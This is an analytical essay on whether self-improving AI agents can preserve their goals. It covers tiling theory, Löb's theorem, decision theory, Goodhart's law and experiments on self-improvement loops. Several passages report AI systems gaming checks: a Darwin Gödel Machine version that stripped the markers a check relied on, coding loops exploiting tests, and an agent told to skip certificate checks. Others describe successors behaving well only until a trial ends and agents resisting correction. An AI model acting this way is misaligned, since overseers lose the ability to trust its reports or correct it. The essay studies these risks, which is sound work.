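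On Monday the agent reasons that its Tuesday self will do only what gets the cylinder copied. It concludes that the cylinder will get copied even without any action on Monday, so it does nothing. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, and this repeats every day, so the studio never receives the cylinder.

Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. Agents of this kind tend to be consistent but unsound: their beliefs don't contradict one another, but some are false. The archive agent never runs into a contradiction, because after any number of days the copying could still happen later. A deadline would solve the problem in this example. On the last permitted day the agent would have no later self to rely on and would have to act, and on earlier days it could reason back from that. But an agent that expects to run indefinitely, through an unlimited series of successors,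 has no last day to reason back from.

A theory of self-trust has to avoid both failures. An agent that bases its trust directly on its own proof system runs into Löb's theorem, while one that bases its trust on nothing may wait forever. Demski and Garrabrant describe the space between these failures as a narrow line. In 2019 they noted that results on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

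### Knowing the goal and trusting oneself

In the cylinder example, the agent knew exactly what it wanted and could have written its goal in one line, so the problem does not depend on a vague goal. The table compares this problem with the problem of stating the goal.

| | Self-trust not solved | Self-trust solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal fully stated** | The agent can prove that particular actions achieve its goal, but it can't approve a successor that will act on proofs of its own. | The agent can guarantee that its successor will pursue the true objective, as long as its assumptions about the successor and the world are correct. |
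| **Goal partly stated** | The agent can't approve the successor's future reasoning, and its written criterion may permit things that it would reject. | The agent can guarantee that its successor will satisfy the written criterion, including where that criterion departs from the true objective. |

In the example, the agent whose successor discarded the original letters had solved self-trust. It had a correct proof about a more capable mind. A better theory of self-trust would not have saved the letters, because such a theory has no bearing on what the agent put into V.

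Fully stating an agent's goal does not prevent the problems that Löb's theorem causes. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The agent and its surroundings are short programs with access to each other's code. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

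Given enough time, the agent takes the five dollars rather than the ten. To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the ten, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, in the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so it takes the five.

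Thinking for longer doesn't help this agent, because the proof is correct. The agent isn't choosing a successor, so its problem is not quite the obstacle to self-trust, but the same theorem applies, and the agent's goal is extremely clear.

### From proof to probability

Demski lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling partly because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thinks maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. He still expects similar reasoning to matter when agents cooperate, although he hopes a related result, Payor's Lemma, can replace Löb's theorem there.

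The change of approach goes back to 2013, when Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles, and Demski and colleagues set out to do so. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent considers what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

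Demski's *Coherent Care* (February 2026) gives an example. A very good predictor shows someone two transparent boxes. The small one always contains money. The large one contains money only if the predictor expects this person, on seeing it full, to leave the small box behind. The person sees that the large box is full. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it is evidence for, both recommend taking both boxes, since the person can see money in each. Updateless decision theory recommends leaving the small box, because agents who would leave it are the ones who find the large box full. An agent that followed either of the other two theories and learned of the arrangement early enough would have a reason to rewrite itself to leave the small box, so its design doesn't tile.

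Demski calls such a choice, viewed from within one state of knowledge, a "decision-point". People who hold what he calls the advice stance typically treat a decision-point as the whole decision problem, but he thinks a different definition of a decision problem is more suitable. This matters for self-modification because an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself is choosing how it will behave at many decision-points.

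Demski and colleagues prove tiling for two versions of Dai's theory. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it, and fairness implies that the two have the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future choice in one enormous calculation has no later decisions to trust, so the Vingean Principle never applies.

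The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to one observation at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will probably press red, it presses red too, and may end up with $5. To get a tiling theorem, Demski and colleagues have to assume such failures of coordination away. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent knows it will follow its decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will select. Their conclusion is that

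E(u | modify itself) ≤ the highest E(u | a) among ordinary actions a,

where E is the expected value by the agent's own beliefs and u is its utility.

This meets the Vingean Principle better, though not completely. It also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the principle. Another weakness is that the agent must reason about its own probabilities in ways that no practical system yet supports.

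The role of u in the proof matters for premise (2). Every line uses u, but no line depends on what u rewards. The proof therefore still holds if V replaces u throughout, and it then shows that an agent that maximises V will see no advantage in changing itself. The agent would keep V, including any mistakes in it. This is a success by the standard of tiling, but it gives little assurance to an agent whose true objective is U.

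### Reasoning with limited computing power

These theorems assume more computing power than any real agent has. An agent with limited time is unsure even of things that follow from what it knows, such as the millionth digit of pi or the output of a long program. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to such claims. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader whose strategy is reasonably simple and quick to compute can make unlimited profit from them. Over time, the probabilities come to reflect patterns that the agent can't yet prove.

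A logical inductor might assign 97 per cent to the claim that a successor's next decision will satisfy V, but it couldn't assign a useful probability to the claim that the decision will be worthwhile until something fixed what "worthwhile" meant. Demski and colleagues find that logical induction doesn't yet support a good enough version of updateless decision theory. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for an agent that acts on the commitments it would have made early on.

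*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the need for unlimited computing power. It replaces the assumption about future choices with an allowance for error. If the agent underestimates the value of its future best choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than the best ordinary action. The paper claims that the average error shrinks to zero with repeated experience. For this result, the agent has to see rewards that track the true value of its actions, and according to a further theorem in the paper, this condition is necessary. If the proofs are right, the agent no longer needs a formula for u, but something still has to supply the correct rewards. The archive agent has no source of rewards for keeping worthwhile records, and if it had one, it could have used that to judge its successor.

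Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

In *Seeking collaborators*, Demski writes that logical uncertainty has the clearest open problems and the easiest new theorems, but that he can imagine researchers solving all of it without learning much about when people can trust an AI system. He guesses that such work mainly covers systems whose values are already specified, and the theorems so far support this, since each takes u as given. He hopes to extend tiling to agents that are uncertain about their values. MATS describes a project that takes a step towards a more human case. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents the progress of AI, and the task is to find out when one should trust the other.

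Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the assumption that self-modifications are a special class of actions that always work as intended. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. His larger hope for 2026 is a formalism that can define concepts such as agency and alignment and can handle changes of ontology. He bases most of that hope on Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of concepts. That work would be more directly relevant to how an agent could state its goal, because a criterion written in terms that survive a change of world model would avoid the problem de Blanc described.

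### Testing a sample

An agent could also test its successor instead of proving theorems about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that researchers built in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with programming tests and keeps rewritten versions of itself according to their scores. A test that looks more promising is for the archive agent to draw boxes at random, let the successor decide on each, and compare the decisions with its own. If the successor made a serious mistake on one box in a thousand, it would get through 3,000 random boxes without one only about 5 per cent of the time. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand.

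The agent hasn't written a rule for this test. It judges the decisions itself, so it only needs to recognise a bad one correctly when it sees it. Premise (2) holds for proofs and for the probabilistic theorems, which take u as given, but it is too strong if "guarantee" also includes statistical evidence of this kind.

The test supports a narrower claim than a proof would. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies only to boxes like those in the sample, and only if the successor behaves as it did during the test and the agent can tell which decisions were bad. If the archive agent had run its test before the successor learned to transcribe handwriting, it would have found every letter still in its box.

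## When a gap between stated and true objectives does harm

Premise (3) is that a more capable successor will reach cases where the written criterion and the true objective differ, and where the difference matters. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar claim, that optimisation "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want. The premise could be false, because a successor might never reach such cases, or might reach them and lose very little.

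### How the omitted part trades off

Suppose the archive agent has 100 units of effort to spend each year. It spends x units on storing records and y on keeping them legible. Its true objective is √x + √y, so extra effort on either task brings smaller and smaller benefits. The agent can't write this formula down, but it uses its judgement to split the effort evenly, which scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Its stated objective is x, the effort spent on storage alone.

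A successor that optimizes the stated objective spends its whole budget on storage. With the same 100 units, it scores √100, which is 10. A more capable successor gets more done, as if it had a larger budget, but with 150 units it still scores only 12.2, and it needs 200 to match its predecessor. A faithful successor with 150 units would score 17.3. Yet the unfaithful successor with 150 units has tripled the archive's performance as measured by the stated objective, because x has gone from 50 to 150.

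The same omission can cost nothing, or everything, if the true objective combines storage and legibility in another way.

| True objective | Predecessor, 100 units split evenly | Successor serving x, 150 units | Successor serving x, 200 units | Faithful successor, 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 100 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| √x + √y | 14.1 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| The smaller of x and y | 50 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

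If the true objective is x + y, leaving legibility out of the statement does no harm, because a unit of storage makes up for a lost unit of legibility. If the true objective is the smaller of x and y, neither is any use without the other, and a successor that ignores legibility scores 0 on any budget. The stated objective is the same in every row, so the agent can't tell from it how much harm the omission will do. The agent can learn something by considering cases, since it would presumably recognise at once that an archive of perfectly stored but illegible letters is worthless. But it can only consider cases for omissions it has thought of.

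A small error in the stated objective may also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a final goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in a state where it earns little. The written reward function is nearly right, but it also gives some credit for an intermediate step. An agent that stays at that step forever earns an average of M/20, which is more than it would average by going on to the goal, so the policy that maximises the written reward never reaches the goal. The paper proves that even a slight confusion of means with ends can have this effect. An archive successor that earned a little reward for every box ready for cataloguing might leave the boxes uncatalogued for the same reason.

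### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, comes from his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Demski and Garrabrant apply all four to robust delegation. The distinction matters to a predecessor because a precaution against one mechanism may not protect against the others.

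Regressional Goodhart happens when someone picks the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure. If a basketball team drafts players on height alone, it will get some benefit, since height and ability are correlated, but less than the general trend suggests. The archive agent faces this problem if it tests several candidate successors and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the test adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 10 candidates will score about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is luck. The best of 100 will score about 3.5, again split evenly between quality and luck. Testing more candidates therefore raises the winner's average quality from 1.1 to about 1.8, but it raises the agent's overestimate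 of that quality by the same amount.

These figures come from a formula that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply to programs that improve themselves:

average overrating = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, h² is ½ and σ is √2, while κ is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. (The formula has a further term for errors that all the candidates share, which averages zero on a fresh test.)

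An agent that knows these quantities can correct for the overrating. In the example, it should halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Other corrections change the ranking. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which true quality again follows the standard normal distribution, but the test adds or subtracts exactly 10 with equal probability. A candidate that scores 9.4 almost certainly has a quality of −0.6, because the alternative, 19.4, is far less likely. A candidate that scores −9.2 almost certainly has a quality of 0.8, so it is the better choice despite its lower score. Such corrections are often too hard to compute, and an agent can trust them only if its assumptions allow for the true pattern of errors.

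Causal Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with a goal, but acting on the measure doesn't bring about the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. An agent can make this mistake when it instructs its successor. Suppose the archive agent has noticed that readers often ask for the records it considers worthwhile, and tells its successor to increase the number of requests. The successor puts the trade catalogues in a handsome case by the entrance, and requests go up, but nothing in the archive has become more worthwhile. The agent could not have predicted this from the old figures, however many it had collected, because the correlation in them was real and they didn't show what would happen if someone intervened.

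In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation leads to options unlike any for which the measure worked. The successor that turned every letter into plain text is an example. The rule "in a format that current software opens" matched "usable" well enough while nobody could transcribe handwriting without error, and it failed only when a successor could exploit it.

Extremal failures can be very hard to foresee. Suppose one candidate successor in 200 has a flaw that gives it an enormous score but makes it worthless, and the agent always picks the top scorer. If it picks from 10 candidates, it gets a flawed one about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 candidates, this rises to 39 per cent, and with 1,000 to over 99 per cent. An agent that had picked from 10 candidates five times would probably have had no trouble, and might conclude that picking from 1,000 would be even better. Better statistics would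 help only if the agent already assigned the flaw some probability. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could have prior beliefs that account for the flaws in proposals a search selected for looking good under those same beliefs.

The last form is adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent manipulates the measure. A candidate that wanted control of the archive for its own purposes, and understood that it was on trial, would have a reason to decide each test box exactly as the predecessor would. The archive agent has no enemies, so it may seem to have nothing to fear here. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a search through a large and varied enough space of programs will come across some that behave as adversaries, whether or not anyone meant to create one. Small trials are unlikely to reveal them, because a weak search seldom finds such programs and because the programs have reason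 to wait until the trial is over. (They are unsure whether wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, belongs under one of these forms or is a fifth.)

Demski and Garrabrant expect the four forms to appear roughly in the order given here as optimisation gets stronger. If they are right, an agent that has dealt with luck in its test scores has dealt with only the mildest problem, and the harder ones will arise with a more capable successor. This supports the first half of premise (3), that the successor will reach the gap, but does not show how much harm the successor will do there.

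### A theorem on incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about the harm. Their model has a human who gives a robot an incomplete objective, and a predecessor and its successor could take the same parts. It makes these assumptions:

- The human cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility is a continuous function that increases strictly with each of them.
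- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot's objective, also continuous and strictly increasing, covers fewer than L attributes.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it reaches the maximum or, if there is no maximum, without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest level. If one of these attributes were above its lowest level, the robot could do better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final. This is how the archive successor ends up spending nothing on legibility.

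The second theorem gives a condition under which this is a disaster: for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. This means that no attribute can rise or fall for ever while utility stays above a fixed level. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete objective brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, harm is not guaranteed in general.

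The objective x + y fails the condition. Suppose x + y can't exceed 100 but y can be negative. The successor could move to x = 1,000 and y = −900, then to x = 1,000,000 and y = −999,900, and the total would stay at 100. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and no loss occurs.

Each of the two harmful archive objectives also violates at least one of the theorem's assumptions. The smaller of x and y doesn't always increase with x, since more storage adds nothing when legibility is the limiting factor. √x + √y applies only down to y = 0, because legibility can't be negative. Under that objective, the successor's score never falls more than 29 per cent below the best possible on its budget. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep getting worse without limit, which is easier to imagine for a community's well-being than for the condition of letters in an archive.

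Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. True utility is the sum of the four, and its highest possible value is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can go below zero and the system optimises only the first two, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen. An agent that judged its successor by the first few months would therefore miss the later decline.

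They also show that the human can do better if she revises the robot's objective at intervals, or if the objective can account for the full state of the world. An agent that has overwritten itself can no longer revise its successor's objective, so revision is possible only if it arranged beforehand for the successor to accept corrections from someone else.

### Limiting how hard the successor optimises

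The theorem assumes that the robot pursues its objective to the end. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is a design for an agent that stops short of this. As Demski and Garrabrant explain it, the agent needs a trusted distribution P as well as its written objective V. P is a way of drawing options at random for which the agent is confident that V is wrong by no more than c on average. It doesn't need to know its true objective U, or which options V gets wrong. The quantilizer ranks the options in P by V, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of these at random. On average, V then overestimates the chosen option by at most

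c / f.

In the worst case, all the error in P falls on the options the quantilizer keeps. These options make up a fraction f of the whole, so their average error is c divided by f.

Suppose the archive agent scores candidate successors out of 100 and trusts that, for programs like those it has run before, the score is wrong by 2 points on average. If it picks at random from the best half, it overestimates its choice by at most 4 points on average. For the best fifth the limit is 10 points, and for the best fiftieth it is 100, which is no protection on a 100-point scale. An agent willing to risk an average error of 10 points should therefore set f to 2/10.

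This is a guarantee about U from an agent that can't state U, so it deserves some attention as an exception to premise (2). But it depends entirely on c, which the agent has to estimate. It might do this by judging a sample of past results. But it wants a successor that can do things no earlier program could, and such a successor will be rare in a distribution of familiar programs, if it is there at all. If the agent widens the distribution to include more unusual programs, it has less reason to trust its value for c. Demski and Garrabrant add that it is tempting to raise the acceptable level of risk, because doing so seems to improve performance until things go wrong, possibly quite suddenly.

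They also doubt that quantilizers tile, since a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it builds a successor. Some candidate successors will be quantilizers, and others will simply maximise V. The agent ranks them by how well it expects them to do on V, and an agent that takes the best option it can find will usually do better on V than one that picks at random from the top fifth. The maximisers are therefore likely to be among the candidates it picks from. If P deserved the agent's trust, the bound still covers the choice of successor, but not the choices that a maximiser makes afterwards.

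### When self-improving programs measure themselves

Many current systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang studied how misleading such scores can be, using Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small test set, which was the same in every generation. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

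The main study, whose design was fixed in advance, included eight loops for each of four combinations of model and task. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 items when the loops used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256. Real accuracy often improved anyway. On a task of sorting questions by type, the smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 test items and 24.2 with 256. But on a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed essentially unchanged, ending 0.6 points below where it began.

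The overstatement mattered most for a system that was already competent. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a good instruction it had written in an earlier run. In the first four runs with 16 test items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on the questions and 14.1 on the bank queries, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0. Only about 5 per cent of the model's further rewrites of the question-sorting instruction were improvements, so most apparent improvements were due to chance. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help over whole runs. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still typically off by nearly 6 points.

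These loops changed only a written instruction, and the errors came from small tests rather than a badly chosen goal. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) examined systems that change their own parameters, and a measure that changes with them. The study trained four code-writing models for five rounds, each on its own output. In each round the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. One condition had no filter. Others used a fixed external check, such as whether the code compiled. In the rest the model judged its own work, for example by scoring each program as good or bad, and the loop kept the top quarter.

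Every model got worse under every filter. In the clearest case of self-judgement, the model's acceptance scores rose while its correctness on standard tests fell. Song and colleagues also give a simple proof of how such a filter can stop working. Let p be the probability that the model writes a given program, and r the probability that it accepts the program. The share of that program in the new training data is

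p × r / (the sum of p × r over all programs).

If the model comes to accept all of its likely outputs at the same rate, r is constant and cancels out. The share is then p, the same as it would be with no filter.

Models with no filter also got worse, so optimising a bad measure was not the whole cause of the decline. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 37.2 per cent. It ended at 4.3 per cent without a filter, 9.8 per cent with the compiling check and 12.2 per cent with self-judgement. Self-judgement gave the best final result on those problems for three of the four models, but on another set it left Qwen2.5-Coder slightly worse off than no filter did. By the fifth round, only 32 per cent of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder had accepted would run, compared with 33 per cent of unfiltered programs and 90 per cent of those that passed the compiling check. The experiment is good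 evidence that a model's opinion of its own work can diverge from the quality of that work, but weaker evidence about how much damage this does.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Song and colleagues' result along with similar ones. In some systems where one part sets problems and another solves them, the two increasingly agree on wrong answers. In others, graders become more lenient while the system gets no better. An agent that measures itself by its latest version's judgement could not detect either problem.

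There is also evidence that self-improvement can damage qualities nobody is measuring. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, warns that a loop may improve one quality while damaging another without anyone noticing. One security method it covers lowered a model's test pass rate from 86.7 to 69.8 per cent. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on a system that rewrites both a working agent and the procedure for improving it. The researchers planted tasks whose websites had untrustworthy security certificates, and the system completed them by giving its agent a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. This resembles the archive's missing rule on legibility, except that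 here the researchers deliberately created the conditions that exposed the gap.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself and keeps new versions according to their test scores. Its developers wanted to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used, so they wrote a check that looked for signs of this in the agents' records. One version scored well by removing the markers that the check relied on, without solving the original problem. *SpecBench* (2026) describes the same danger in coding loops generally, where a single edit can exploit the tests and violate the intended specification. This can happen even if the agent is not especially clever or hostile, as long as the search tries enough edits and the scoring favours one that exploits the tests.

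### Measures that hold up

One could object that this is too gloomy, since people constantly rely on imperfect measures and many of them work. Exam results miss much of what makes a good doctor, but few patients would prefer a surgeon who had failed. In the example with normal distributions, picking from more candidates always led to a better successor. The question-sorting models in Hu and Tang's study improved a great deal while optimising tests of only 16 items.

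Pu and colleagues report a larger gain from a coding agent that edited its own program 15 times. It solved 17 per cent of a set of 50 software problems at the start and 53 per cent at its peak. Picking the highest score tends to inflate the result. With 50 problems, chance alone moves a score near the peak by about 7 points, and the luckiest of 15 or so equally good versions would gain perhaps 12. Most of the 36-point rise is therefore probably a real improvement, unless the edits happened to suit those particular problems.

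These successes count against any claim that optimising a proxy must end badly, but they are less useful for judging what happens to the parts of a goal that a statement omits. In each case the researchers had a written criterion, such as the right label for a question, that captured nearly all they wanted from the task. The worst that could happen was that a small sample misrepresented that criterion. If an agent leaves legibility out of its stated goal, a larger sample of storage figures won't correct the omission. Evidence from weak optimisation is also a poor guide to strong optimisation if extremal and adversarial failures appear as suddenly as Demski and Garrabrant fear. But nobody has shown that these failures will appear for every incomplete goal, and they would do no harm for an objective like x + y.

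The claim in premise (3) that a successor "will" reach cases where the difference matters is therefore too strong. The argument still works if the predecessor merely can't rule out a harmful case, because a guarantee has to cover every situation in its scope. To rule such cases out, the predecessor would have to know something about how the omitted parts of its goal trade off against the rest, and an agent that can't state those parts often won't know this.

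If the archive agent could establish that its true objective had the form √x + √y, even without being able to say exactly what counted as legible, it could work out two things. A successor devoted to storage would never lose more than 29 per cent of what was possible, and it would need more than twice the agent's own capacity to be an improvement. With a capable enough successor, this guarantee of limited loss could be worth having.

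## Preserving a goal by copying it or pointing to it

Premise (1) is much weaker if an agent can point its successor to its goal, or can copy the goal without reading it, as a clerk can photocopy a contract in a language he doesn't know. Both methods are easiest for an agent whose goal is stored in a part that it can separate from the rest.

### Agents that keep their utility function

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because a future self that shares those goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out when this holds. In one version of their model, the agent chooses the utility function it will use next as part of each action, and it can choose any function. The function scores each step between 0 and 1, and each step counts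 γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1.

Suppose the archive agent has a utility function like this in a separate component that scores each year, and γ is 0.9. If the agent leaves the component alone, it expects 0.6 every year, for a discounted total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. It could instead install a component that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to look after the records, and the original function would give only 0.1 from the second year on. Everitt and colleagues define three ways an agent might compare these plans.

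| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act in the future | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future (the result is the same) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | 6 | 1.5 |

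The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. No plan can beat that, so rewriting the goal is always optimal for it. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if it would keep following its present policy, so it sees no difference between the plans and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents designed with a dualistic picture of the world, like Alexei's. The realistic agent foresees what it would do after the rewrite. It values the rewrite at 0.6 for the first year and 0.1 for each year after that, so it leaves the component alone.

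Their main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. Even if the agent later changes policies, each action it takes will be as good, by the original utility function, as the one its first policy would have chosen. The other two calculations both allow arbitrarily bad results, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. The theorem covers only situations the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might act badly in others.

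This answers part of premise (1) well, because the agent in the theorem never has to describe its utility function. It only has to run the function on the futures it is considering, as the archive agent can run its appraiser on a box. A sealed component that the agent could run but not read would work equally well.

The model relies on strong assumptions about that component, though. The utility function is explicit and separate from the agent's beliefs, so the agent can keep or replace it as a unit. The archive agent's appraiser, by contrast, is a trained network, and its preferences may be held in the same parameters that it uses to recognise handwriting and read dates. The utility function's inputs are histories of actions and observations, whose format never changes. The agent also knows what each modification will do, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues wanted to relax next. And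 it already chooses optimally, so a successor couldn't have better judgement. The theorem is therefore about an agent staying the same, while stable self-improvement also requires it to get better.

A further drawback of realistic agents is that they will resist correction if their makers gave them the wrong utility function. If the function was supposed to change as the agent learned more, the agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. An archive agent that was still deciding how to treat sound recordings would then want to stop learning before it had decided.

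### Copying through five kinds of change

How well copying works depends on what else changes when the agent improves.

| Change | What must stay the same | Does copying preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | The program's verdict on any given box | Yes, though a faster agent will face different choices |
| More copies | The verdicts, and whatever the goal refers to | The verdicts, yes. The reference may shift if the goal mentions the agent itself |
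| New world model | The link between the goal's terms and things in the world | No. The copied program still expects descriptions in the old terms |
| Further training | The learned goal, while the parameters that hold it are changing | No, except in a backup |
| New system trained from scratch | The learned goal, in a network with a different internal arrangement | No. The new network has no matching place for the copied parameters |

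Faster hardware is the easiest case. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls it a limited and relatively low-risk improvement, although he thinks even speed might produce new goals. He compares it to a simulated human brain running very fast, which would face different opportunity costs and struggle to deal with objects in a slow world. If the archive agent ran a thousand times faster, a reader's ten-minute question would last about a week by the agent's clock, and it might well start sending readers standard replies. Its appraiser would still give the same verdict on every box, so I wouldn't call this a new goal without more evidence.

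Running more copies does not change the verdicts either, and an exact copy has the same program. Salib still sees two dangers. First, a large group of copies may behave in ways that none of them want, as companies and governments often do. Second, the goal may refer to the agent that has it. Let u(x) be the number of worthwhile records that agent x holds. The original wants to maximise u(original), but its copy, running the same program, wants to maximise u(copy). If there is only one set of parish registers, they will compete for it.

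Salib expects such goals by default, because a training objective usually has to reward a system for its own actions. Rewarding a system whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would teach it very little. But if the archive agent was the only one keeping records during training, "records survive" and "I keep records" would have earned the same score, so it could have learned either goal. If the agent knew its goal contained the word "I", it could replace the word with its name before copying, so that both programs would have the goal of the original agent holding the registers. But if the agent can't read its goal, it may not know whether the word is there.

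Even a perfect copy of the appraiser is hard to use with a new world model. The appraiser takes a description of a box and returns a verdict. If the successor no longer thinks in terms of boxes and documents, it has to translate its descriptions before the appraiser can use them, and the copied program doesn't contain the translation. An agent that never wrote its goal down can therefore still face de Blanc's ontological crisis.

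Further training changes the parameters. A backup keeps the old goal but doesn't preserve it in the successor. The agent could freeze the parameters that matter and train the rest, if it knew which ones they were. In the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues studied, the parameters that mattered most for a choice were in different layers even in models that had learned the same preferences. Even freezing the right ones might not be enough, because changes to earlier layers would alter the signals they receive about the same box.

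### Sharing the training objective

A system trained from scratch can't reuse the old system's parameters, but it can be trained on the same objective. That objective is usually a short program, so the agent might be able to find and read it even when its learned goal is hidden. Salib examines this idea with the example of an agent that makes paper clips.

If the objective credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor given a copy of that objective becomes its predecessor's rival. Salib therefore considers a case where both systems share a single objective function, which runs on one set of hardware and returns one value for both. He argues that the two can still have different goals.

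During training, the first agent earned its score by bending metal into paper clips. It may have learned to value the bending and not the clips, since both led to the same reward. It then trains a successor on the same objective. The successor looks for better methods and finds that casting clips in moulds is much faster. The objective rewards casting, so the successor learns to value it. The successor scores much higher on the objective, but it is using up metal that the first agent wanted bent.

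The predecessor can't easily repair this by writing an objective that rewards bending. It would first have to discover that it values bending, which it can't read from its parameters. Learning about the original objective also wouldn't make the predecessor care about it. People now know that natural selection shaped them for reproductive fitness, but they still value food and pleasure for their own sake.

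There is experimental evidence that training can produce goals like this. Salib describes a program that learned to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. Its objective rewarded only opening chests, but in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

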